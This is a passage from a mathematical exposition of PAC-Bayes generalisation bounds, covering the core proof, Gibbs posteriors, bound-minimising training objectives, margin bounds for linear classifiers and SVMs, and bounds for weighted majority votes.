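which depends on n alone. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, used Stirling's formula for factorials to show that this sum is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8, and Germain and colleagues later noted that a computer can check the smaller cases, as *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) recalls. Maurer also showed that replacing 0-1 losses with other losses between 0 and 1 that have the same mean cannot raise the average. The constant is slightly generous. For n = 10,000 his finer estimate is 127 instead of 200, which would lower the certificate in the example by less than 0.0001.

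Now average the same quantity over the prior. For a sample S, let

Z(S) = E_{h∼P}[ exp( n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ) ].

Because P does not depend on the sample, averaging over classifiers and samples gives the same result in either order, so the average of Z over samples is also at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so Z(S) ≤ 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Nobody can compute Z(S), because it contains the unknown true risks, but the proof only requires it to be small on most samples.

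It remains to pass from P to Q. For any function f of the classifier,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[eᶠ].

This is the change-of-measure inequality. To derive it, rewrite the average under P as an average under Q:

E_P[eᶠ] ≥ E_Q[ eᶠ · P/Q ] = E_Q[ exp( f − ln(Q/P) ) ] ≥ exp( E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) ).

The last step is Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms gives the result. With f(h) = n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)), it becomes

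n·E_Q[ kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z(S) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).

The binary kl is convex, so the kl between the two average risks is no larger than the average of the kls. Dividing by n completes the proof.

### Why the learner may search as greedily as it likes

Only one step in this proof, the inequality Z(S) ≤ 2√n/δ, depends on chance. Z depends on the prior, the sample and the data distribution but not on the posterior Q, so whether this step holds is settled before the learner chooses Q. The change-of-measure inequality always holds, for every pair of distributions. Whenever Z(S) ≤ 2√n/δ, the bound therefore holds for all posteriors simultaneously.

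The union bound needs a separate failure probability for each classifier. In the PAC-Bayes theorem, a single set of bad samples covers every posterior, even when there are infinitely many. The learner can therefore run gradient descent for any number of steps, restart it from many different points and keep the posterior with the lowest certificate. On a bad sample, the search may well end at a posterior whose certificate is false, but at most a fraction δ of samples are bad.

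Any algorithm that outputs a posterior with this certificate is thus self-bounding in Freund's sense. Freund's query tree had to cover the runs the algorithm might have made on other samples, whereas the PAC-Bayes certificate needs only the posterior the algorithm reached. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, notes that such bounds remain valid even if the learner searches only part of the space and misses the best candidate.

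The prior cannot be chosen as freely as the posterior. Each prior has its own Z and hence its own bad samples, so a learner that will choose among ten priors after seeing the data must decide in advance how to divide δ among them, for example by giving each a failure probability of δ/10.

### One classifier, and a thousand copies of it

If Q puts all its weight on one classifier h, the Gibbs classifier always uses h, and the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). The theorem then becomes

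kl( R̂(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ [ ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

This is the penalty from the Occam bound with an extra ln(2√n). For the best of the thousand coin-tossers, which made 34 errors on 100 examples, the certificate is 0.59 and the union bound is 0.56, so both are vacuous.

The extra term loosens the bound, but the theorem lets the learner spread the weight over many candidates. Suppose the thousand candidates are all copies of one classifier. A learner with a uniform prior can leave Q equal to P, which makes the divergence zero. For 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term in the cruder form of the theorem is then 0.17, compared with 0.22 for the union bound and 0.12 for Hoeffding's bound for one classifier fixed in advance. Spreading the posterior's weight over different candidates with similar errors also reduces the divergence, though by less than in this extreme case.

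If the prior is continuous, each individual classifier has prior probability zero, so a posterior that puts all its weight on one classifier has infinite divergence from the prior. For families such as neural networks with real-valued weights, the theorem therefore gives a guarantee only for randomised classifiers, and extending it to a fixed network requires a further argument.

### The posterior that minimises the bound

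The posterior with the lowest bound has a simple form if the bound is linear in the empirical risk and the divergence. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives such a bound from the work of Olivier Catoni. The proof follows the same route, but with λn(R(h) − R̂(h)) in place of n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)). Hoeffding's inequality then limits the average of the exponential to exp(λ²n/8). For any λ > 0 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

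R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λ/8 + [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ] / (λn).

Even with the best λ for the earlier example, about 0.40, this gives only 0.151. Its advantage is that it can be minimised exactly. Only two of its terms depend on Q, so the learner needs to minimise

λn·R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P).

The minimiser is the Gibbs posterior,

Q_λ(h) = P(h)·exp( −λn·R̂(h) ) / c,

where c = E_P[ exp(−λn·R̂(h)) ] makes the weights add up to 1. To check this, insert Q_λ into the definition of the KL divergence, which gives

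KL(Q‖Q_λ) = λn·R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln c.

Since c does not depend on Q, minimising the objective is the same as minimising the left-hand side, which is zero when Q = Q_λ and positive otherwise. Despite the shared name, a Gibbs classifier can use any posterior, not only the Gibbs posterior.

With the 0-1 loss, n·R̂(h) is the number of errors that h makes on the sample, so each error multiplies the weight of h by e^(−λ). At λ = 0.5, ten extra errors divide a classifier's weight by about 150. A classifier with a thousand times the prior weight of another can therefore make up to 13 more errors and still have the larger posterior weight. The posterior approaches the prior as λ approaches zero and concentrates on the classifiers with the fewest errors as λ grows.

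λ is thus an exchange rate between fit and distance from the prior. It is the amount of divergence that the learner will accept in return for one error fewer on the sample. Every bound implies such a rate at each posterior. For the PAC-Bayes-kl certificate of 0.107 above, it is about 0.82. If the learner could remove ten of the Gibbs classifier's 500 errors by adding less than 8 to the divergence of 200, the certificate would fall.

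The linear bound requires choosing λ before seeing the data. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem has no λ and holds for every posterior, so a learner can compute Gibbs posteriors for many values of λ and keep the one with the lowest kl certificate. According to *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020), the kl theorem behaves like a linear bound that holds for all values of λ at once, with an extra term of order ln(√n)/n.

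Bayes' rule is a special case. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the observed label, then exp(−n·R̂(h)) is the likelihood of the labels, and the Gibbs posterior with λ = 1 is the Bayesian posterior. Other values of λ raise the likelihood to a power, which *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2019) describes as a tempered likelihood. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so the theorem above does not cover it directly. For the 0-1 loss, the best posterior is typically not the Bayesian one.

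McAllester showed that when the set of classifiers is finite, a Gibbs posterior also minimises his own bound, which has a square root. For this bound, the right λ depends on the divergence of the resulting posterior, and there can be several local minima. He also found that a much simpler posterior does nearly as well under mild conditions. It keeps the prior's relative weights for classifiers whose empirical risk falls in a band of width 1/n and gives all others zero weight. Its divergence is the logarithm of 1 over the prior probability of the band, so it depends on how much of the prior lies on classifiers with a low empirical risk, not on how many of them there are. Freund had asked for a better measure of complexity than the number of classifiers at the leaves of his tree, and this prior probability provides one.

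### How the theorem reached this form

The first step toward the PAC-Bayes theorem was *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997), in which John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson gave a Bayesian method a guarantee that holds even if the prior is wrong.

*Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) presented the Occam bound for lists of classifiers and a first theorem for randomised ones. It appeared in July 1998 at the same conference as Freund's paper on self-bounding algorithms. The theorem required the posterior to be the prior restricted to some set U of classifiers and rescaled, which makes the divergence ln(1/P(U)). If U holds 1% of the prior, the divergence is 4.6, even if U contains infinitely many classifiers. McAllester and Freund both computed the complexity penalty after seeing the data. McAllester later thanked Freund, Langford and Blum, among others, for their comments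 on his work.

A year later, in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999), he extended the theorem to arbitrary posteriors. The journal version of 2003 has the bound

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2 ] / (2n − 1) ).

For the example with n = 10,000, this gives 0.153. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trace the idea of learning a posterior by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound to his 1999 work.

In 2001, Langford and Matthias Seeger replaced the difference between the two risks with the binary kl, which was the largest single improvement for classifiers with few errors. The form that Maurer quotes from earlier work has ln(2n/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ) and n − 1 in place of n. It lowers the certificate in the example from 0.153 to 0.108. Seeger's 2002 paper applied the theorem to Gaussian process classifiers, a Bayesian method that works with a continuous family of functions. Seldin and others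 now cite that paper for the theorem.

Maurer's note roughly halved the remaining logarithm by replacing 2n with 2√n. This lowers the certificate in the example only from 0.108 to 0.107. Maurer called the improvement "not spectacular", but noted that it matters more for the confidence parameter. With 10,000 examples, a bound that previously had a failure probability of 1 in 100 now has one below 1 in 10,000. He also proved that the average of the exponential is at least √n for the 0-1 loss, so removing the √n would require a different kind of proof. He considered Markov's inequality the loosest step.

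Catoni's 2007 monograph developed bounds with a parameter such as λ, along with the Gibbs posteriors that minimise them. Some of these bounds have no ln n, but Maurer notes that they multiply the divergence by a constant greater than 1, which loosens them more when the divergence is large. Catoni also proved the first oracle bounds in PAC-Bayes, which compare the risk of the learned posterior with the best risk any posterior could achieve. A learner can't compute an oracle bound, because it contains the unknown risks, but the bound can show how quickly the method improves with more data, unlike a certificate of 0.107 on one sample. Alquier, who wrote his doctoral thesis with Catoni, complained in 2021 that many researchers still overlooked the techniques in the book, and that as a reviewer he often had to reject papers that proved known bounds again.

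## Turning the bound into a training objective

The PAC-Bayes theorem lets a learner search for the posterior with the lowest certificate, but it does not provide a search method. The certificate kl⁻¹(R̂(Q), K), where K is the right-hand side of the theorem, has no closed form, and bisection only finds its value for one posterior at a time. Most training uses gradient descent, which needs the gradient of the objective with respect to the parameters. A learner can either replace the inverse with a slightly larger function that has a closed form, or differentiate the inverse directly.

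### Formulas in place of the inverse

The theorem limits kl(p‖q) to K, where p is the empirical risk of the Gibbs classifier and q is its risk. Any simpler lower bound on kl(p‖q) is then also at most K, and solving that inequality for q gives an explicit bound on the risk. Pinsker's inequality gives the cruder version of the theorem, q ≤ p + √(K/2). This version is loose when the risks are small, because kl(p‖q) then grows much faster with the gap between p and q than Pinsker's lower bound does.

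A refined inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q) for q > p, follows the kl more closely at small risks. It gives

q ≤ p + √(2qK),

which has the unknown risk on both sides. Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari (2019), in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, solve this as a quadratic inequality in √q and obtain the PAC-Bayes-quadratic bound,

R(Q) ≤ ( √(R̂(Q) + K/2) + √(K/2) )².

When this bound is below 1/4, it is lower than Pinsker's. It expands to p + K + √(2pK + K²). Tolstikhin and Seldin had derived a similar bound, p + 2K + √(2pK), in 2013.

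García-Pérez and colleagues improved on both in 2025. Their "tighter refined Pinsker" bound uses the inequality kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q(1 − p)), which replaces K with (1 − p)K in the quadratic bound. Their "refined Tolstikhin–Seldin" bound is p + K + √(2pK), which is always below the quadratic bound and the original Tolstikhin–Seldin bound. Both proofs show that the difference between the kl and its replacement is zero at q = p and does not decrease as q increases.

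For K = 0.0208, the value in the running example (10,000 examples, a divergence of 200 and δ = 0.05), the bounds compare as follows:

| Bound | p = 0 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 0.102 | 0.152 | 0.602 | 1.002 |
| Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.042 | 0.137 | 0.686 | 1.135 |
| Quadratic | 0.042 | 0.121 | 0.667 | 1.116 |
| Tighter refined Pinsker | 0.042 | 0.118 | 0.613 | 0.963 |
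| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.665 | 1.114 |
| Exact inversion | 0.021 | 0.107 | 0.601 | 0.950 |

García-Pérez and colleagues found that for any combination of empirical risk p and K, one of three bounds is the lowest of all the formulas they studied. The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is best for small p and moderate K, the tighter refined Pinsker bound for large p, and Pinsker's bound for large K. Pinsker's bound is also almost exact when p is near 0.5. At p = 0.05, it is tighter than the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound once K exceeds about 0.15, which is a divergence of about 1,500 for 10,000 examples.

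No one needs to report any of these numbers as the final certificate. Bisection computes the exact value in a fraction of a second, and the theorem covers whatever posterior the learner found, even by minimising a different formula. The choice of formula matters because it affects which posterior the learner finds. García-Pérez and colleagues point out that a training objective works through its gradient, which is a weighted sum of the gradients of p and K. The ratio of the two weights therefore matters more than how close the formula comes to the exact value.

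This ratio is how much extra divergence removing one error can offset. In the running example, it is 0.82 for the exact certificate, 0.41 for Pinsker's bound, 0.47 for the original Tolstikhin–Seldin bound, 0.59 for the quadratic and tighter refined Pinsker bounds, and 0.70 for the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound. A learner that minimises Pinsker's bound would reject a change that removes one error and adds 0.6 to the divergence, although the change would improve its certificate. All five bounds have a lower ratio than the exact certificate, so minimising any of them keeps the posterior too close to the prior in this example.

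### The PAC-Bayes-λ bound

Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, start from the same inequality, q ≤ p + √(2qK), but remove the square root. For any λ > 0, √(2qK) is at most λq/2 + K/λ, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. Moving λq/2 to the left and dividing by 1 − λ/2 gives, for all λ between 0 and 2,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) / (1 − λ/2) + K / ( λ(1 − λ/2) ).

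Unlike the linear bound derived from Catoni's work, this one holds for all posteriors and all λ at once, because λ is introduced only after applying the kl theorem, which already accounts for the randomness of the sample. The learner can therefore tune λ on the training data without adding a correction to the bound.

Both halves of the minimisation have closed-form solutions. For a fixed λ, the best posterior is again the Gibbs posterior Q_λ. For a fixed posterior, the best λ is

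λ = 2 / ( 1 + √(1 + 2R̂(Q)/K) ),

which is never above 1. In the running example it is 0.59, and the bound is 0.121, the same as the quadratic bound. The two always agree at the best λ. Thiemann and colleagues alternate between the two updates. Neither can raise the bound, so the procedure converges.

It may not converge to the lowest point. The bound is convex in the posterior for a fixed λ and convex in λ for a fixed posterior, but not in both together. Substituting Q_λ into the bound leaves a function of λ alone,

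F(λ) = [ ln(2√n/δ) − ln E_P[ exp(−λn·R̂(h)) ] ] / ( nλ(1 − λ/2) ).

Let V be the variance of R̂(h) when h is drawn from Q_λ. Thiemann and colleagues prove that F has a single minimum, which the alternating updates then find, if every λ between √(ln(2√n/δ)/n) and 1 satisfies at least one of these conditions:

- 2·KL(Q_λ‖P) + ln(4n/δ²) > λ²n²V
- R̂(Q_λ) > (1 − λ)nV

The conditions fail when V is large, that is, when the posterior divides its weight between classifiers with clearly different numbers of errors. For a finite list of classifiers and a uniform prior, Thiemann and colleagues give a version that the learner can check in advance. It limits how many classifiers can be moderately worse than the best one. With 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, at most ten may make between 3 and 917 more errors than the best one.

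In their counterexample, one classifier makes no errors on 200 examples, and about 2.7 million others make 20 errors each. With δ = 0.25, a posterior spread over the 2.7 million has an empirical risk of 0.1, almost no divergence, and a bound of about 0.196. A posterior concentrated on the perfect classifier has an empirical risk of 0, a divergence of 14.8, and a bound of about 0.195. Mixtures of the two have higher bounds, so there are two local minima, and the starting value of λ determines which one the updates reach.

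Such cases seem to be rare in practice. On eight benchmark datasets, Thiemann and colleagues trained many small classifiers on a few points each and weighted them by minimising the bound. The longest list for which their theorem guaranteed a single minimum ranged from 23 to 160 classifiers, depending on the dataset, but F was convex in every experiment. The resulting weighted votes were about as accurate as a single large classifier trained with cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the part left out, and they took far less time to train.

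*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) applies the same technique to a bound that contains a square root. Its learner alternates between improving the posterior and computing the best λ, then evaluates the original bound at the final posterior.

Computing the Gibbs posterior requires the average E_P[exp(−λn·R̂(h))], which is a simple sum for a finite list of classifiers but usually intractable for a continuous family. Random sampling can approximate it, but Germain, Lacasse and colleagues object in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers* (2009) that sampling gives no real control over the precision. They instead restrict the posterior to a family with a few parameters, such as Gaussians, and minimise the bound by gradient descent.

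### Differentiating the inverse

The exact certificate also has a gradient that a computer can calculate. Although q has no formula, it satisfies the equation kl(p‖q) = K, and this still holds after a small change in the posterior. The changes in p, q and K must therefore balance:

(∂kl/∂p)·∇p + (∂kl/∂q)·∇q = ∇K.

The partial derivatives of the binary kl are

∂kl/∂p = −ln( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

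∂kl/∂q = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

Solving for ∇q gives

∇q = [ q(1 − q)/(q − p) ] · [ ln( q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)) )·∇p + ∇K ].

This technique is called implicit differentiation. At each training step, the learner finds q by bisection, inserts it into the two bracketed coefficients, and uses them to weight the gradients of the empirical risk and the divergence. It doesn't have to differentiate the bisection. In the running example, the common factor is 1.67 and the logarithm, which is the exchange rate given above, is 0.82. Removing one error from the 10,000 examples lowers the certificate by 0.00014, and adding one unit of divergence raises it by 0.00017.

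Germain and colleagues used this gradient in 2009 for linear classifiers. Reeb, Doerr and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds*, derived it for any posterior with adjustable parameters. They trained regression models on the exact bound, counting a prediction as an error if it missed by more than a set tolerance. Their certificates were often less than half as large as those of other Gaussian process methods. Although Germain's group had already trained on this bound, Reeb's group believed that no one had, and attributed this to the perceived difficulty of the derivatives. In 2025 García-Pérez and colleagues wrote that the 2009 technique seemed to have gone unnoticed, but Reeb's group had already used it, as had *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) and *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees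 for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024).

The factor q(1 − q)/(q − p) in the exact gradient shrinks towards zero as the certificate approaches 1. At p = 0.5 and K = 5, it is about 0.00002, whereas the slope of Pinsker's bound is 0.16. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) notes that optimisation may therefore stall when it starts from a vacuous bound. Pinsker's bound is useless as a certificate when it exceeds 1, but its gradient still gives the learner a direction. Dziugaite and Roy chose it for this reason when they trained neural networks on a PAC-Bayes bound in 2017.

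### What the bound becomes for a linear classifier

For linear classifiers, every quantity in the bound has a simple formula. A linear classifier h_w turns an input into a vector of features φ(x) and predicts the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·φ(x), where w holds one weight per feature. Take as the prior a standard Gaussian, in which every weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and as the posterior the same Gaussian with its centre moved to w. The divergence is then

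KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/2.

The number of features does not appear in the bound, so it also works with kernels, functions that let a learner use very many or even infinitely many features without listing them.

The Gibbs classifier draws a weight vector v from the posterior and predicts the sign of v·φ(x). This score follows a Gaussian distribution with mean w·φ(x) and standard deviation ‖φ(x)‖, so the probability that it falls on the wrong side of zero is

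Φ( y·w·φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖ ) = Φ( ‖w‖·Γ(x, y) ).

Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds a. Γ(x, y) is the normalised margin, y·w·φ(x) / (‖w‖·‖φ(x)‖), which lies between −1 and 1. When h_w classifies the example correctly, the margin is positive and increases with the example's distance from the boundary relative to the length of φ(x). The empirical risk of the Gibbs classifier is the average of these probabilities, so computing it requires no sampling.

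The length of w does not affect the predictions of h_w, but it does affect the certificate. Suppose that 10,000 training examples all have a normalised margin of 0.2, and that δ = 0.05. With ‖w‖ = 10, the Gibbs classifier has an empirical risk of 0.023 and a divergence of 50, and the certificate is 0.043. With ‖w‖ = 16, the empirical risk falls to 0.0007, the divergence rises to 128, and the certificate is 0.016. Beyond that, the increase in divergence outweighs the reduction in empirical risk, and at ‖w‖ = 20 the certificate is 0.021. The learner may try every length and keep the best, because the theorem holds for all of them.

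These certificates apply to the Gibbs classifier. The risk of the ordinary linear classifier h_w is at most twice that of the Gibbs classifier, because whenever h_w misclassifies an input, at least half of the weight vectors drawn around w misclassify it too. At the best length in the example, this gives a bound of 0.033 for h_w.

### From margins to parameter selection

Langford and Shawe-Taylor, in *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002), were the first to connect the theorem with margins in this way. Their posterior matches the Gaussian prior in every direction perpendicular to w. Along w, it keeps only the tail of the Gaussian beyond a threshold μ, which gives a divergence from the prior of ln(1/Φ(μ)). If all training examples have a margin of at least γ, the risk of the Gibbs classifier is at most about 9/(2γ²n) for large n. For γ = 0.25, their bound falls below 1 at around 100 examples and below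 0.5 at around 200. Earlier margin bounds of the same type had constants of around 1,000, compared with 9 or 18 in theirs. They considered the bound tight enough for real decisions, although they reported no experiments. Their bound has a free parameter to optimise, which *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds* later solved for explicitly.

In *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2006), Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor used the bound to choose settings for support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers trained to separate two classes by a wide margin. An SVM needs a value for C, which sets how heavily margin violations are penalised, and usually a kernel width. Ambroladze and colleagues trained an SVM for each of 225 combinations and kept the one with the lowest certificate. This takes one training run per combination, whereas ten-fold cross-validation takes ten.

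They repeated this on 50 random splits of four datasets. On breast cancer and waveform data, the selected SVMs had average test errors of 0.073 and 0.089, close to the 0.072 and 0.085 from cross-validation. The gap was larger on ringnorm (0.026 against 0.017) and image segmentation (0.074 against 0.024). The certificates ranged from 0.198 to 0.334, two to eight times the test errors. Certificates that far above the error can still rank candidates correctly, but they did not do so reliably on the image data.

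A learner can vary C freely, because it affects only the posterior. Changing the kernel width changes the features and therefore the prior, so the learner must divide δ among the 15 widths. Germain and colleagues made this correction in their experiments. It adds only ln 15, or about 2.7, to the divergence.

### Gradient descent on the certificate

The next step was to let the bound choose w itself, which Germain and colleagues did in 2009. They used two objectives. One is the exact kl certificate, and its gradient is the implicit one with ∇K = w/n and

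∇p = (1/n) · Σᵢ Φ′( yᵢ·w·φ(xᵢ)/‖φ(xᵢ)‖ ) · yᵢ·φ(xᵢ)/‖φ(xᵢ)‖.

The other objective comes from a bound by Catoni that holds for a value of C fixed in advance:

R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −C·R̂(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / (1 − e^(−C)).

For C = 0.82 in the running example it gives 0.106, slightly less than the 0.107 from the kl theorem, because it has no ln(2√n) term. But a learner would have to guess the right C beforehand, and each candidate value requires its own minimisation. To minimise this bound over w, the learner minimises

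C · Σᵢ Φ( yᵢ·w·φ(xᵢ)/‖φ(xᵢ)‖ ) + ½‖w‖².

The SVM's objective has nearly the same form:

C · Σᵢ max( 0, 1 − yᵢ·w·φ(xᵢ) ) + ½‖w‖².

The SVM and the PAC-Bayes objective both add up a loss that falls as the margin grows, and both penalise the squared length of w. In the SVM this penalty is a regulariser, a term that discourages complicated solutions. In the PAC-Bayes objective it is the KL divergence, so the bound justifies it. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) built on this objective for problems where the training data and the new data come from different distributions.

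The SVM's hinge loss is convex and has no upper limit, so an example with length 1 and a score of −5 has a loss of 6. The PAC-Bayes loss, known as the probit loss, is an S-shaped curve that never exceeds 1, and the same example has a loss of almost exactly 1. One badly mislabelled example therefore cannot dominate the training. But the curve is nearly flat for such examples, so the gradient does little to correct w when the label is right and w is wrong. The PAC-Bayes objective is also not convex, so gradient descent can stop at a local minimum. Germain and colleagues describe the SVM's objective as a convex relaxation of theirs. Its local minima are all global, but its solution may not minimise the PAC-Bayes objective.

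They ran the descent from 10 random starting points for C up to 10 and from 100 for larger C. The exact kl certificate isn't convex either, but in their experience it tended to have only one local minimum, so a single run was enough.

They tested the methods on 19 two-class datasets with 104 to 4,062 training examples. PBGD1 minimised the kl certificate on all the training data, so it was a self-bounding algorithm in the modern sense. PBGD3 minimised the simpler objective and chose C by ten-fold cross-validation. They compared both algorithms with SVMs using the same kernel and with AdaBoost, which builds a weighted vote one simple rule at a time. For the AdaBoost comparison, the features were rules that test a single attribute against a threshold.

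PBGD1 had a lower certificate than AdaBoost and the SVM on all 19 datasets, but it was never significantly more accurate than either on the test data. AdaBoost was significantly more accurate than PBGD1 on two datasets, and the SVM was on three. On the tic-tac-toe data, with 479 training examples, PBGD1's Gibbs classifier had a certificate of 0.426 and its linear classifier had a test error of 0.365. The SVM had a certificate of 0.555 and a test error of 0.081.

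PBGD3 was competitive with AdaBoost and the SVM, and none of the three was clearly best. On tic-tac-toe it had a test error of 0.077 and a certificate of 0.548. Since the implicit gradient is proportional to the gradient of the simpler objective with C set to the bound's current trade-off between loss and divergence, PBGD1 and PBGD3 differ mainly in how they set C. The probit loss with a squared-length penalty was therefore a good objective, but minimising the bound led to a poor value of C. With a few hundred examples, the bound penalises divergence so heavily that w stays short and the Gibbs classifier's predictions remain noisy.

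Even where PBGD1 learned well, its certificate was loose. On the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with 500 training examples and the threshold rules as features, the certificate was 0.184 for a Gibbs classifier with a test error of 0.055. The linear classifier had a test error of 0.020, but its guarantee is twice the Gibbs certificate, or 0.368.

Germain and colleagues obtained much lower certificates with PBGD2, which used half of the training data to choose the centre of the prior. Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues (2012), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors*, later used the same idea in two SVM-like algorithms whose regularisers favour a smaller bound.

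## Weighted majority votes

AdaBoost's classifier is a weighted majority vote over simple rules. Each rule, or voter, picks a label, and the vote outputs the label with the largest total weight. Random forests are also majority votes, usually with equal weights, over many decision trees trained on random parts of the data. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, they form a posterior Q over the voters, so a learner can choose them by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound.

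The theorem, however, bounds the risk of the Gibbs classifier, which follows one randomly drawn voter, and the vote can be much better than its average voter. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) describes the extreme case. If just under half of the weight, say 49%, lies on wrong voters on each input, the Gibbs classifier errs 49% of the time and the vote never errs. Doubling the Gibbs risk, as in the previous section, guarantees only that the vote's risk is at most 0.98.

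### Bounds from one voter, and from two

Let W(x, y) be the total weight of the voters that misclassify the example (x, y). With two labels, the vote errs when W ≥ 1/2, if ties count as errors. With more labels, the vote may still be right when W ≥ 1/2, because the wrong voters may split their weight among several labels. The probability that W ≥ 1/2 is therefore an upper bound on the vote's risk. The average of W over new examples is the Gibbs risk R(Q).

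Whenever W ≥ 1/2, 2W is at least 1. Averaging over examples gives the first-order bound, where MV is the majority vote:

R(MV) ≤ 2R(Q).

Whenever W ≥ 1/2, 4W² is also at least 1. The average of W² is the joint error e(Q), the probability that two voters drawn independently from Q both misclassify the same new example. This gives the second-order bound, which Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*:

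R(MV) ≤ 4e(Q).

The C-bound uses both averages. W has mean R(Q) and variance e(Q) − R(Q)², and the one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits how often a quantity with a given mean and variance can exceed a threshold. If R(Q) is below 1/2, then

R(MV) ≤ C(Q) = ( e(Q) − R(Q)² ) / ( e(Q) − R(Q) + 1/4 ).

Breiman proposed this bound for random forests in 2001, and Lacasse and colleagues brought it into PAC-Bayes theory in 2006.

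With two labels, two voters disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. If d(Q) is the probability that two randomly drawn voters disagree, then R(Q) = e(Q) + d(Q)/2, and the last two bounds become

4e(Q) = 4R(Q) − 2d(Q)

C(Q) = 1 − (1 − 2R(Q))² / (1 − 2d(Q)).

For a given Gibbs risk, more disagreement lowers both. The first-order bound does not change.

If R(Q) ≤ d(Q), the C-bound is the lowest of the three bounds and the first-order bound is the highest. Otherwise the first-order bound is the lowest and the second-order bound is the highest. The condition R(Q) ≤ d(Q) means that when one randomly drawn voter errs, a second one errs on the same example at most half the time. When the condition holds, no bound that uses only R(Q) and e(Q) can improve on the C-bound, because the error of some majority votes equals it. In these votes, W is exactly 1/2 on a fraction C(Q) of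 inputs and a smaller constant on the rest.

If three voters have equal weights and each is wrong on a different third of the inputs, the majority vote is always right, because two correct voters outvote the third on every input. The Gibbs risk is 1/3. The joint error, the probability that two independently drawn voters are both wrong, is 1/9, and the disagreement is 4/9. The first-order bound is therefore 2/3, the second-order bound 4/9 and the C-bound 0.

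If the three voters are instead copies of one classifier with risk 0.1, they never disagree and voting does not reduce the risk. The first-order bound is then 0.20, the C-bound 0.36 and the second-order bound 0.40. Real ensembles lie between these cases. If voters err independently, each with risk 0.3, the first-order bound is 0.6, and as the number of voters grows the second-order bound approaches 0.36 and the C-bound approaches 0.

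The binomial bound (Shawe-Taylor and Hardoon, 2009; Lacasse and colleagues, 2010) is based on drawing N voters instead of one or two. When W ≥ 1/2, the probability that at least half of the N voters err is at least 1/2, so the vote's risk is at most twice the overall probability that at least half of them err. With N = 100, the bound is below 0.001 in the three-voter example.

### From these bounds to certificates

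All of these bounds contain unknown probabilities, which the learner has to estimate from the sample. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem covers the joint error when applied to pairs of voters. The prior and posterior over pairs are P×P and Q×Q, so the divergence doubles to 2·KL(Q‖P). For the binomial bound, the divergence becomes N·KL(Q‖P). The C-bound needs an upper bound on the Gibbs risk and a lower bound on the disagreement.

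Suppose the three voters each err on exactly a third of 10,000 examples, the posterior equals the prior, and δ = 0.05. The first-order certificate is 0.71 and the second-order certificate is 0.50, not far above the bounds themselves, which are 2/3 and 4/9. The C-bound certificate is 0.44, although the C-bound itself is 0. The Gibbs risk and the disagreement are uncertain by only about 0.02, but 1 − 2d(Q) is 1/9, so small changes in d(Q) change the ratio in the C-bound a lot.

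On real forests, the loss from estimation can reverse the order of the bounds. Masegosa and colleagues trained random forests of 100 trees on 17 datasets. Each tree trains on a random sample of the data, so the examples left out of that sample can measure its errors without a separate test set. With equal weights, the second-order certificate was the lowest on five datasets and the first-order certificate on most of the others. No version of the C-bound was lowest on any dataset. The joint error of two trees can be measured only on examples left out of both samples, roughly a ninth of the data, compared with about a third for a single tree. Training each tree on half as many points leaves more examples out of both samples, which lowered most of the second-order certificates but slightly reduced accuracy.

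The disagreement does not depend on the labels, so with two classes a learner can also estimate it from unlabelled data. As a rule of thumb, Masegosa and colleagues expect this to help only when the number of unlabelled examples exceeds the square of the number of labelled ones.

### Why the first-order bound picks a few voters

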